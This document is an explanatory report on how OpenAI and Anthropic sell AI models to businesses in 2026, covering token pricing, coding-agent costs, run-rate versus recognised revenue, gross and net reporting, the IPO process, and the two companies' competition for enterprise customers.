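# OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: competition for business customers and the race to go public

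## How AI companies sell to businesses and how a company goes public

On 4 November 2026, OpenAI president Greg Brockman told a *Wall Street Journal* technology conference in Napa, California, that the company would be ready in 2027 for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. He also said that most of OpenAI's revenue now came from business customers, as Kitson reported in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026).

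OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Its closest rival, Anthropic, makes the Claude models and listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, fifteen days after Brockman spoke. Both companies sell access to AI models that read and write text and computer code. Their largest source of revenue is enterprise sales, meaning sales to companies and other organisations, so anyone who buys a share in either company is betting on what businesses will pay for AI in future. To judge whether the shares are worth buying, an investor needs to know how each company bills its customers and how it calculates its revenue from those bills.

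### What a business buys

The simplest product is metered use of a model through an API, the interface that lets a customer's software call the model. For example, an insurer's claims system sends a document to the model and gets a summary back. The insurer pays for both by the token, the small unit of text that models read and write. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts a token at roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word. Text the model writes costs more than text it reads, five times as much on both companies' newest models.

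Discounts and surcharges adjust the basic rate. Anthropic halves the price for batches of requests that can wait. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists discounts of 30 per cent for eligible background requests with a two-hour completion window and 40 per cent for those with an eight-hour one. A faster mode costs double. Under its September 2026 price list, OpenAI doubled the input rate for long requests, while Anthropic charged the same rate per token for a request of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000. Under an arrangement called caching, customers pay far less to reuse text that the model has recently processed. Large customers can also negotiate their own discounts.

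Most office workers never use an API. Their employers buy them seats, which are subscriptions to an application such as ChatGPT Enterprise or Claude's Team plan. A traditional seat has a fixed monthly price however much the employee uses the application, which is a problem for the seller because every answer uses computing capacity. In June 2026 Anthropic included its new model Fable 5 in its subscription plans for only two weeks. After that it planned to require usage credits until it had spare capacity, as Constellation Research reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI has gone further with some of its largest customers. Under its rate card for token-based ChatGPT Enterprise agreements, in a copy of 31 October 2026, OpenAI charges for the tokens each chat uses, whereas it used to charge by the message. An employer's bill under such an agreement can change every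 month even if its headcount stays the same.

OpenAI and Anthropic compete hardest over coding agents, which are AI programs that carry out software tasks over many steps. Anthropic's is Claude Code and OpenAI's is Codex. When a developer describes a bug, the agent opens the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. At each step the model usually has to read the record of the job so far, so the input grows as the work goes on, and caching matters much more than it does for a single question. On OpenAI's enterprise rate card, Codex charges cover scheduled automations, code review and "delegated workers", as well as tasks that a developer starts by hand, so some of that use happens without a developer present.

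A business can also buy the same models from a cloud provider, usually one that already hosts its data and invoices it monthly. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider operates the Claude service and invoices the customer. On Claude Platform on AWS (Amazon's cloud) and Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic meters the use, converts it into one-cent units and reports the total every hour to Amazon's or Microsoft's marketplace, which adds it to the customer's cloud bill. The customer may hardly notice the difference. *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), from the price tracker ModelIndex.ai, listed Anthropic's newest model on 10 November 2026 at the same price direct from Anthropic and through Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The route can still matter a great deal for the accounts because of the rules on gross and net reporting, which are discussed later.

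### A coding bill at November 2026 prices

Anthropic's price list includes a sample coding session in which the agent reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000. Claude Opus 5.5, the model that Anthropic recommends for most coding work, costs $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million of output, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. One such task then costs:

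- input: 50,000 × $4 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.20
- output: 15,000 × $20 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.30
- total: $0.50

If a firm has 100 developers who each give the agent 10 tasks a day, 20 working days a month, it pays $10,000 a month for 20,000 tasks, or $100 per developer. If 40,000 of the 50,000 input tokens in each task are repeated and billed at the cached rate of $0.20 per million, the cost per task falls to about 35 cents and the monthly bill to about $7,000.

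The same calculation, without caching, gives the following results for both companies' main models. The OpenAI prices are as of 17 November 2026 and come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates*.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One task | 100 developers, one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | $2 | $10 | $0.25 | $5,000 |
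| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $4 | $20 | $0.50 | $10,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | $8 | $40 | $1.00 | $20,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $8 | $40 | $1.00 | $20,000 |

Models use different numbers of tokens for the same job, so the table, which assumes they all use the same number, can be far off. Astra and Fable have identical list prices, yet OpenAI, comparing its own model with a rival's, estimated that Astra's cost per task was 5 per cent of Fable's on a test called Agents' Last Exam. Anthropic's figures show the same kind of gap between its own models. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether code is good enough to merge into a real open-source project, Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 a task at its "High" effort setting, as Franzen reported. Opus 5.5, at half the price per token but on its "Max" setting, cost $12.82 a task for nearly the same score.

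Effort settings control how long a model works on a problem before it answers, and they are one reason spending can grow without new users. At "Max" effort, Fable cost an average of $44.70 a task on the same test and scored lower than at the cheaper setting just below. The test's problems are hard and far bigger than the 50-cent session above. But if the 100 developers sent only the hardest tenth of their tasks to Fable and kept the rest on Opus 5.5, the firm's monthly bill would rise from $10,000 to $22,440 at High effort, or to $98,400 at Max, with no new hires or extra seats.

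Bills also grow when developers trust the agent with longer jobs, run several at once, or let it start work on a schedule. They can shrink just as fast when prices fall or customers switch models. In November 2026 both companies cut the input and output prices of their top models by 20 per cent, and a customer can move routine work to a cheaper model without anyone's permission. Accountants and investors call this income consumption-based revenue, because the customer pays for the amount used rather than a fixed subscription. Net revenue retention, which measures how this revenue changes over time, is the amount a fixed group of customers pays now as a percentage of what the same group paid a year earlier. If the firm in the example were the seller's only customer and its bill rose from $10,000 to $22,440 in a year, net revenue retention would be 224 per cent.

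### Recognised revenue, run-rate revenue, gross and net

Recognised revenue is the revenue a company counts under accounting rules for a period that has ended. A company may count a sale only as it delivers the service, regardless of when the customer pays. Suppose a customer signs a one-year contract on 1 October for $1.2 million of access, spread evenly over the year, and pays in full that day. By 31 December the seller has delivered three months of access and recognises $300,000. The other $900,000 is part of its remaining performance obligations, which are contracted revenue the company has not yet recognised. Purely metered use often adds nothing to this balance because the customer has not committed to buying more than it has already used.

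Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a year. If a company earns $1 million in January, $2 million in February and so on up to $12 million in December, its recognised revenue for the year is $78 million, but its run-rate revenue at the end of December is $144 million, or twelve times that month's revenue. Recognised revenue records what the company earned, while run-rate revenue is what it would earn over the next year if every month matched December. That figure is too low if growth continues and too high if December was unusually busy. No accounting standard defines run-rate revenue. One company may multiply a month by twelve and another a single week by fifty-two, and some combine subscriptions and metered use by different methods. The choice of period can change the figure considerably for a business whose customers can double or halve their use within weeks.

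Gross and net reporting are two ways to record sales made through a partner. If a hospital pays a cloud provider $100 to use a model and the provider keeps $25, the AI company receives $75. The AI company records $100 of revenue and $25 of cost under gross reporting, or $75 of revenue under net reporting. Profit is the same either way, but revenue is a third higher under gross reporting. If all of the company's sales went through such a partner, its ratio of market value to revenue would be a quarter lower under gross reporting, which would make the shares look cheaper.

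US accounting rules require an AI company to report revenue gross or net depending on who controls the service before the customer receives it. If the AI company does, it is the principal in the sale and reports gross; if the cloud provider does, the AI company reports net. Evidence of control includes who is responsible for making the service work and who sets the price. Deciding who has control requires judgement about contracts, and two AI companies with similar customers may report revenue differently because their contracts with partners differ. That complicates any comparison of OpenAI's revenue with Anthropic's.

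### From confidential draft to first trade

A private company can publish any of these measures, or none. Going public changes that, starting with the S-1, the registration statement that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. The S-1 contains the prospectus, which gives investors audited accounts and describes the business, its risks, its main shareholders and the planned use of the money raised.

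The first version of a company's S-1 is usually a confidential draft, which the SEC reviews before the public can see it. Congress created this route in 2012 for smaller companies, and SEC staff opened it to companies of any size in 2017. It appeals to companies because they can learn what the SEC objects to and withdraw without showing their accounts to competitors. Filing a draft does not commit a company to selling shares or to a date for doing so. A company may announce that it has filed, but SEC rules limit the announcement to a few basic facts. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026, a week after Anthropic (Ghaffary and Lipschultz, 2026, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic*).

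SEC staff then read the draft and send written comments. The first set usually arrives after about four weeks. The staff might ask how the company calculates its run-rate revenue, or why it counts the full price of sales made through a partner as revenue. The company answers and amends the draft, often over several rounds. The staff check whether the disclosure is complete and clear. Their approval does not mean that the shares are a good investment or fairly priced.

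A company that filed confidentially must next publish its S-1, along with the earlier drafts, at least 15 days before its roadshow begins. The roadshow is a series of presentations, normally lasting a week or two, in which executives and the underwriters, the investment banks running the sale, pitch the shares to fund managers. Since 2019 any company has been able to sound out large institutional investors even before it files. Everyone else gets a first full look at the accounts in the public S-1 and has at least 15 days to read them before the roadshow.

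For the roadshow, the company adds an estimated price range to the prospectus. SEC staff expect the range to be a genuine estimate. For shares above $10, it should span no more than 20 per cent of its top figure, so a range with a top of $50 should start no lower than $40. The banks collect orders from investors, and the company may move the range up or down in response to demand. Once the SEC declares the registration statement effective, the sale can legally go ahead. The company and its banks set the final price, usually on the evening before trading starts, and decide how many shares each investor gets. The banks commonly hold an option to buy up to 15 per cent more shares at the same price in the following weeks.

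The shares first trade on the exchange, typically the next day, at a price that matches the waiting buy and sell orders. The company receives none of the difference between that price and the offering price. If it sells 10 million shares at $50, it raises $500 million before fees. If the first trade is at $60, the extra $100 million belongs, on paper, to the investors who received shares the night before. A big first-day jump is good publicity, but it also suggests that the company could have charged more.

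Employees and early investors generally cannot sell their shares right after an IPO because they have signed a lock-up, an agreement with the underwriters to hold the shares for a set time, most often 180 days. The SEC does not require a lock-up, but the company must disclose its terms in the prospectus. Some agreements release shares in stages. The dates matter to outside investors because an IPO often covers only a small part of a company's shares, and many times that number can become available for sale when the lock-up ends.

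### What a listing brings and what it costs

The obvious benefit of going public is cash, which AI companies need in large amounts for the data centres that run their models. City AM's *OpenAI eyes $1 trillion IPO as soon as 2026* gave investment in AI infrastructure and a fund for acquisitions as reported motives for an OpenAI listing. Private companies can also raise money from funds and wealthy backers, but OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the public markets are larger in an April 2026 interview with the Associated Press, carried by Fortune (2026).

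A listed company can buy another business with its own stock, and the seller can see the stock's current market price. Staff paid partly in shares can sell them once the lock-up ends, without waiting for the company to arrange a private sale. The company can also sell more shares later.

In exchange, the company gives up control over what outsiders know. A listed US company publishes audited accounts every year and unaudited ones every quarter, and its chief executive and finance chief personally certify them. It must also report major events, generally within four business days. If one customer accounts for a tenth or more of its revenue, it must disclose that. In June 2026, as Fortune noted, OpenAI had not publicly disclosed how much money it was making or when it planned to turn a profit. Friar said the company was already "acting with the good hygiene of a public company", for instance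 by measuring revenue the way the SEC requires of listed companies. This is good preparation, but outsiders cannot check the figures until OpenAI publishes an S-1.

Going public also increases a company's legal liability for misleading statements. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who bought shares in an IPO can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out something important, and they do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Directors and underwriters are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. To sue over later statements, investors must generally show intent or recklessness. Federal law also gives listed companies some protection for forecasts that carry suitable warnings, but not for forecasts made in connection with an IPO, even when the share price depends mostly on future growth.

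## How Anthropic gained business customers, 2023 to early 2026

Anthropic disclosed little about its revenue beyond occasional run-rate figures until it filed its S-1 in October 2026. The filing showed audited revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to the news agency IANS in *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Revenue grew about ninefold in 2024 and twelvefold in 2025.

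The run-rate figures below come from an Anthropic funding announcement (2025), Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and *Anthropic* by Rolfes (2026), an analyst at the data company PitchBook.

| Date | Run-rate revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $87 million | Futurum |
| Start of 2025 | about $1 billion | Anthropic |
| August 2025 | over $5 billion | Anthropic |
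| End of 2025 | $9 billion | Rolfes |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | Rolfes |
| March 2026 | $19 billion | Futurum |
| April 2026 | $30 billion | Rolfes |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion | Rolfes |

The audited accounts fit these run rates fairly well. If the run rate had climbed in a straight line from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, recognised revenue for the year would have been about $5 billion. The actual figure was $4.6 billion. According to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026), Anthropic recognised $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. That is about $19 billion a year, roughly halfway between the run rates at the start and end of the quarter.

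Some readers mistook run rate for revenue. Quartz (2026) gave Anthropic's "annual revenue" for 2025 as $10 billion, more than twice the audited figure. Chief executive Dario Amodei added to the confusion by telling CNBC that the business had grown "80-fold" in the first quarter of 2026, a remark the investment firm InterCapital repeated. The run rate had roughly tripled that quarter. Amodei probably meant the annualized rate, since a business that triples every quarter grows about 80-fold in a year.

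Rolfes estimates that businesses supplied 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, and InterCapital estimates 85 per cent. The company had 300,000 business customers by September 2025, but much of the later growth came from big accounts. The number of customers paying more than $1 million a year rose from about 500 to more than 1,000 in two months in spring 2026.

### Coding models and Claude Code

Most analysts begin their explanations of Anthropic's growth with Claude Code. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, Rolfes called it the biggest catalyst of that growth. *Anthropic's Opportunity is Theirs to Lose* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) credited it for Anthropic's lead among business customers.

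Anthropic released the agent in February 2025 and launched it fully in May. OpenAI followed with a command-line version of Codex in April and a cloud version in May, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile. A head start of two or three months can't explain much by itself, and the quality of the underlying models probably mattered more. As late as June 2026, Rolfes cited scores of 69.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 58.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering tasks, but thought such leads fade within six to twelve months.

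Claude Code's sales were large but made up a minority of Anthropic's total. They were running at more than $500 million a year in September 2025 and passed $1 billion within six months of the launch, according to Futurum. In February 2026 they reached $2.5 billion, or 18 per cent of Anthropic's run rate that month. Between August and February, the company added about $9 billion of run-rate revenue, about $2 billion of it from Claude Code.

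If coding drove the growth, much of the revenue must have come from outside Claude Code, most likely through the API. Companies such as Replit buy access to models and build them into their own coding tools, and Anthropic's figures for Claude Code would not include those sales. A widely quoted estimate gave Anthropic 54 per cent of the enterprise coding market. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* pointed out that this figure came from a survey by Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, so it does not settle whether coding drove the growth.

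Agents also changed how much each customer could spend. Because an agent rereads the record of its work at every step, its token use grows faster than the length of the job. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record:

- A single question takes 2,000 tokens of input.
- A job of 10 steps takes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 110,000.
- A job of 20 steps takes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420,000.

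Doubling the length of a job nearly quadruples the amount of text the model processes. Caching removes most of the cost of the repeated text, but a developer who moves from asking questions to delegating whole jobs still uses far more tokens.

In June 2026 an early Anthropic investor said companies were starting to notice how much they spent on Claude, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). The article also cited a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40 per cent reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10 per cent.

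### Clouds, company data and consultants

Buying Claude through an existing cloud provider saves a large organisation the work of approving a new supplier. It also gave Anthropic, a young company with a small sales force, access to the cloud providers' customers. Amazon and Google offered Claude well before Microsoft, which added it to its Foundry service in November 2025, after most of that year's growth. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft kept OpenAI's main models off Amazon's and Google's clouds throughout 2025, so an Amazon customer could add Claude to its existing account but had to go elsewhere for GPT models.

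Nobody outside Anthropic knew how much revenue cloud sales brought in. Rolfes guessed that Amazon and Google, which are also large shareholders in Anthropic, accounted for 15 to 30 per cent of the total. Anthropic reports cloud sales gross, so its $47 billion run rate includes money that the cloud providers kept.

Another obstacle was that a model is of limited use to a business if it cannot access the business's data. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, addressed this. Under the protocol, a company puts a small program called a server in front of a database or application. The server gives the AI application a list of available actions, such as searching contracts by date. When the model requests an action, the server carries it out and returns the result. A firm with 5 AI applications and 20 data systems might need 100 separate connections without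 a common standard, but only 5 clients and 20 servers with one.

MCP helped bring Claude into companies that already used OpenAI's models. Early in 2026 the legal publishers Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, both of which worked with OpenAI's models, announced MCP connections to Claude, according to Legal Geek's *AI game plans*. But the protocol is open, and OpenAI adopted it in 2025. A company that has set up MCP servers for Claude can also use them with a rival's model, which makes Claude easier to replace.

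In January 2026 Anthropic launched Cowork, an agent for office work that reads and edits files and carries out long tasks for people who don't write code. It came too late to contribute to growth in 2025, and its share of the jump from $14 billion in February to $47 billion in May is unclear. But it clearly affected investors. After Anthropic added a plug-in for legal work on 2 February, shares in legal publishers plunged. RELX, the parent of LexisNexis, had its steepest one-day fall since 1988, according to Pajkovic (2026) in *Why Lawyers are Switching to Claude AI (2026 Guide)*. A commentator in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* argued that Cowork helps individual employees but lacks the scale of enterprise software.

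Anthropic also built up a sales organisation. In 2025 it hired its first chief commercial officer, Paul Smith, according to Contrary Research, and in 2026 it committed an initial $100 million to training and supporting partners that sell or install Claude. The consultancy Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. If Deloitte paid the starting price of an enterprise seat, $20 a month, for every employee, Anthropic would receive about $113 million a year before usage charges, or about a quarter of one per cent of the May 2026 run rate.

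Consultancies can bring in far more business through their clients than through their own use. PwC uses Claude internally and also builds it into projects for other companies. Sacra reported that one of these projects cut an insurance underwriting process from 10 weeks to 10 days. If results like that are common, insurers will pay for a great many tokens, but a single workflow is little evidence of how the average project performs.

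### Safety and advertising

In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic attributed its growth partly to its focus on safety, arguing that safety research makes its models more reliable. InterCapital made a similar argument about customers in regulated industries. Both had an interest in presenting Anthropic favorably to investors. A reputation for caution may well lead a bank to consider Claude, but its effect is hard to separate from that of model quality, since a bank also wants a model that makes few mistakes.

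A dispute with the US military publicly tested that reputation. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei a deadline to allow unrestricted military use of Claude, and Anthropic refused, according to the software company Cledara (2026). Three days later President Trump ordered government agencies to drop Anthropic, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal the same day. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 per cent, and Legal Geek put the rise in Claude downloads at 51 per cent.

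These phone app figures show how consumers felt. Anthropic's run rate more than doubled between February and April, so the loss of government work did not stop its growth. But it was already growing very fast before the dispute, and there is no good way to tell how many companies bought Claude because of Anthropic's stand.

The case that advertising won Anthropic business customers is even weaker. In February 2026, as OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, Anthropic ran a Super Bowl campaign promising to keep Claude ad-free. The campaign may have made Claude better known to people who later asked for it at work. But OpenAI's test covered the free version and the cheap Go plan, not the products it sells to large companies, so corporate buyers could already get ChatGPT without ads.

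### Legal software companies and a supplier that competes with them

Spellbook sells software that reviews and edits contracts inside Microsoft Word. Its 5,000 customers include law firms and the legal departments of LG, Dropbox and eBay. Early on it tried to adapt, or fine-tune, a model of its own, but gave up. It chose Claude for document editing, its product's central feature, according to Anthropic's *Spellbook runs 530,000 contract reviews a month with Claude*. The case study was written to promote Claude, but it is unusually specific about how a customer compares models.

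Spellbook mainly measured how many of the suggested edits lawyers accepted. Its engineers also ran the same contract review ten times and scored how consistently the model flagged the same problems. Customers had complained that they needed to run a review three or four times to find everything, so in 2026 Spellbook moved its reviews from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the more expensive Opus 4.6. It also used Anthropic's Fable model to draft criteria for judging the other models, and its legal experts then checked the criteria. By mid-2026 its software ran about 15 configurations of Claude agents for contract review alone, and its programmers worked in Claude Code. Jordan Weir, a senior engineer at Spellbook, said Anthropic had been "substantially ahead" of its rivals many times in three years.

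By then Anthropic was also a competitor. It followed the February plug-in with Claude for Legal, which launched with twelve plug-ins for different areas of legal practice, according to the newsletter CO/AI. By November it could edit Word documents with tracked changes for a fraction of the price of an enterprise legal AI seat, as Pajkovic (2026) acknowledged in *Why Lawyers are Switching to Claude AI* on Spellbook's own website. The competition seemed to help Spellbook at first. Its weekly demonstrations for lawyers rose from about 200 in December to 450 after the news about Claude's legal tools, according to Sacra's *AI Headlines Lifted Spellbook Demos*.

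In November 2026, Forbes reported that Spellbook had moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Claude for Legal entered its market. Sacra, which relayed the report, attributed the move to tension between Anthropic and the companies that buy its models. That is plausible, since few companies like to fund a competitor. But Spellbook was still praising Claude months after the legal plug-in appeared, in a case study that mentions Fable 5, which was released in June. Price may also have played a part. In October OpenAI was offering discounts to Replit and other large buyers, and the software company Rippling had moved its coding work from Anthropic to OpenAI, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

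Spellbook was well placed to switch. Its chief executive, Scott Stevenson, said most of the value it adds is "in the harness that goes around the models", meaning the software that feeds contracts to the model and puts its edits back into Word. Spellbook owns that harness and can connect it to another company's model, and its tests work on any model. Rolfes's argument about Claude Code applies much less to companies that buy through the API. Rolfes had argued that Claude Code is so deeply embedded in customers' development and compliance systems that a better rival model would not displace it, which may be true of a bank's engineering department. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that much of its revenue has no long-term contract behind it (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*).

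Harvey, a legal AI company valued at $8 billion, faced the same threat but stayed with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Winston Weinberg, told Bloomberg Government that the February announcement had not changed Harvey's strategy and that Claude remained one of the models its customers used. When Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, it included Harvey as an agent that lawyers could use inside Claude. Harvey gained a new way to reach lawyers, but it also became what CO/AI called "a tenant," dependent on Anthropic for some of its distribution as well as for a model.

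### OpenAI's consumer business in the same years

OpenAI was much larger than Anthropic throughout this period. Its reported revenue for 2025 was about $13 billion, nearly three times Anthropic's. In a podcast released on 31 October 2025, the investor Brad Gerstner put that figure to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who replied that the company was doing "well more revenue than that" (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*).

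Gerstner had asked how a company of that size could commit to spending $1.4 trillion on computing. Altman's answer is also the best guide to why OpenAI put consumers first. He was betting that ChatGPT would keep growing, that OpenAI would become an important AI cloud, that its consumer devices would become a significant business, and that AI would automate science. Of these, only ChatGPT was already a success. More than 1 billion people used it each week by August 2026, and OpenAI could sell them subscriptions, show them advertisements and eventually offer them a device. Anthropic had no comparable audience, so it had much less to lose by concentrating on businesses.

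Microsoft probably influenced OpenAI's priorities too. It was OpenAI's top investor and sold OpenAI's models to companies through its Azure cloud, so OpenAI could reach many large businesses without building a large sales force of its own. But OpenAI depended on one cloud while Anthropic was selling through that cloud's rivals. The partnership was also expensive for Microsoft, whose accounts implied that OpenAI had lost about $12 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

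In December 2025, Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic's revenue might well pass OpenAI's within a year, calling this "maybe even the most likely world". Fortune (2026) later described the remark as prophetic. By June 2026, Rolfes put Anthropic's run rate at $47 billion and OpenAI's at $25 billion to $33 billion, although gross reporting of cloud sales inflated Anthropic's figure.

The shift was even faster among first-time buyers of AI tools. In early December OpenAI had 60 per cent of their spending on the two companies, and by mid-March Anthropic had over 73 per cent of all such spending, according to Ramp's card and payments data in Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026). That same week the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was considering pulling back from video generators, browsers and devices to concentrate on business customers.

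## OpenAI turns to business customers, January to July 2026

The *Wall Street Journal* published its report on 16 March 2026, a few days after a company-wide meeting at OpenAI. At the meeting, Fidji Simo, who ran the applications division and left in July, told staff to concentrate on coding tools and sales to companies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (2026), Simo warned that OpenAI must not "miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests".

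The side quests were mostly products from 2025: the Sora video generator, the Atlas web browser, shopping features in ChatGPT and a device that OpenAI was developing with the designer Jony Ive. Altman had compared the approach to "betting on a series of startups". Current and former employees told the *Journal* that the company had lost focus and that managers often moved computing capacity between teams at short notice. Sora's app had briefly topped Apple's App Store before its use levelled off. OpenAI dropped it in late March (Heath, 2026).

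Simo also wanted to make ChatGPT "a productivity tool" and turn its customers into heavy users of computing, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Targets Q4 IPO as ChatGPT Pivots to Enterprise Applications*. OpenAI earns more from heavy use where it bills by the token. The company already had more than 9 million business users.

### Missed targets and lost customers

In late April the *Journal* reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained ground in coding and enterprise sales (summarised in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports*, 2026). Managers probably knew about some of these shortfalls by the time Simo spoke.

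Anthropic was only part of OpenAI's problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* reports that ChatGPT had also missed a target of 1 billion weekly users by the end of 2025, that too many subscribers were cancelling, and that Google's Gemini chatbot was growing quickly. Some of the revenue shortfall may therefore have been in consumer sales, and its total size is unknown. Gene Munster, an investor whose firm owns a stake in OpenAI, told Roytburg (2026) in *OpenAI’s bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster* that the targets might have been stretch goals.

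Friar, the finance chief, had reportedly warned colleagues that OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue grew too slowly. Friar and Altman called the story "ridiculous" and said they agreed on buying as much computing capacity as they could, according to The Standard's *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets*. Their response denied a rift over spending but did not address the missed sales targets.

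Ramp's payments data, which show first-time buyers moving to Anthropic between December and March, are better evidence of what OpenAI was seeing that winter than the most quoted figures for its lost market share. *An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026) gave Anthropic 40 per cent of companies' spending on language models in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI 27 per cent, down from 50 per cent about 18 months earlier. But its chart labels the 2026 figures as interpolated, and the source it links to is a 2025 report by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

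### The first quarter's accounts

OpenAI had revenue of about $5.7 billion in the first quarter and burned $3.7 billion of cash, both three times as much as a year earlier. The Information, a technology news site, reported the figures from documents that OpenAI had shared with shareholders, and OpenAI did not comment on them publicly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI burned $3.7bn in the first quarter, The Information reports*.

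News coverage that spring gave several different figures for OpenAI's loss, because each measure counts different costs.

| Measure | First quarter of 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash burned | $3.7 billion | Cash spent beyond cash received, before new funding |
| Adjusted operating loss | about $7 billion | Running costs beyond revenue, without stock-based pay and some other items |
| Operating loss | $9.3 billion | The same, with stock-based pay included |
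| Net loss | over $21.3 billion | Also includes $12.4 billion from revaluing investors' rights, which cost no cash |

The two operating losses are consistent because the adjusted one excludes stock-based pay, which was more than $2.3 billion. OpenAI told investors that its adjusted loss was $1.22 for every dollar of revenue, or about $7 billion in total. Rolfes wrote that OpenAI had "burned" the $7 billion, but that is nearly twice the cash it used. An operating loss is a poor guide to how fast a company is using cash, because the company can book a cost in one quarter and pay it in another.

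A large funding round left OpenAI with more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March. That would last almost five years at the rate the company burned cash in the first quarter. But in February, according to Rolfes, OpenAI projected that it would burn $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027, which would exhaust the reserve before the end of 2027 unless it raised more.

Sales growth was better than the missed targets suggest. OpenAI's goal for the year was $30 billion, and Rolfes thought reaching it would take "meaningful H2 acceleration", since four quarters like the first would bring in only $22.8 billion. But growth of about 19 per cent a quarter would be enough. Revenue that triples in a year grows about 32 per cent a quarter on average, so OpenAI could slow down considerably and still reach $30 billion.

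OpenAI's weakness was in business sales. Denise Dresser, who joined as chief revenue officer in January, wrote in *The next phase of enterprise AI* (2026) that enterprise customers supplied more than 40 per cent of revenue, and that she expected enterprise revenue to match consumer revenue by the end of the year. Forty per cent of OpenAI's first-quarter revenue is $2.3 billion. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $4.7 billion. Assuming that businesses supplied 80 per cent of it, they paid Anthropic about $3.8 billion.

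Gross reporting accounts for some of that gap. In an internal memo of 12 April, Dresser claimed that it inflated Anthropic's $30 billion run rate by about $8 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's leaked memo says new "Spud" model will make all its products*. Reducing Anthropic's first-quarter sales by the same proportion would leave it with about $2.5 billion from businesses, close to OpenAI's level. If the 80 per cent assumption is about right, Anthropic had roughly matched OpenAI's sales to businesses with far fewer users, even after Dresser's correction.

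### Codex and the "superapp"

Codex was OpenAI's main hope for winning developers back. On 8 April, Dresser reported that Codex had 3 million weekly users and had grown more than fivefold since the start of the year. Weekly users passed 4 million by 28 April and 5 million by early June. OpenAI saw coding as a way into other office work. Its own sales team used an agent that researched potential customers, scored them, wrote to the promising ones and updated the sales records. In March, though, The Decoder put the share of Codex use outside coding at a low single-digit percentage.

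OpenAI published no revenue figure for Codex. Rolfes took the omission as a sign "that the number is not yet competitive" with Claude Code, which was bringing in about $2.5 billion a year. This is a reasonable guess, but private companies also withhold good numbers, and Codex revenue is hard to separate because many users had subscriptions that also covered ChatGPT. Munster argued that serious developers had already moved to Codex, so the weak sales of early 2026 dated from before it was good enough.

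On 20 March the *Journal* reported that OpenAI would combine ChatGPT, Codex and the Atlas browser in one desktop "superapp", with Brockman temporarily in charge. Anthropic already offered its chatbot, Claude Code and Cowork in a single desktop app. With a combined product, an accountant who uses ChatGPT to draft emails could hand a whole spreadsheet job to an agent without the employer buying or approving anything new. Dresser argued that ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users gave OpenAI an advantage here, because employees already knew how to use ChatGPT.

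Companies that build their own software could still buy the API separately, but Dresser wanted staff to "stop thinking like a company with separate product lines". OpenAI also offered Frontier, a platform where companies can build agents, connect them to their data and control what each may do. Early customers included Oracle, State Farm and Uber. Dresser wrote openly in the memo that each workflow running on Frontier would make OpenAI harder to remove. Spellbook could move its spending away from Anthropic because it owned the harness around the model, but a company that builds its agents on Frontier relies on OpenAI for much of its harness.

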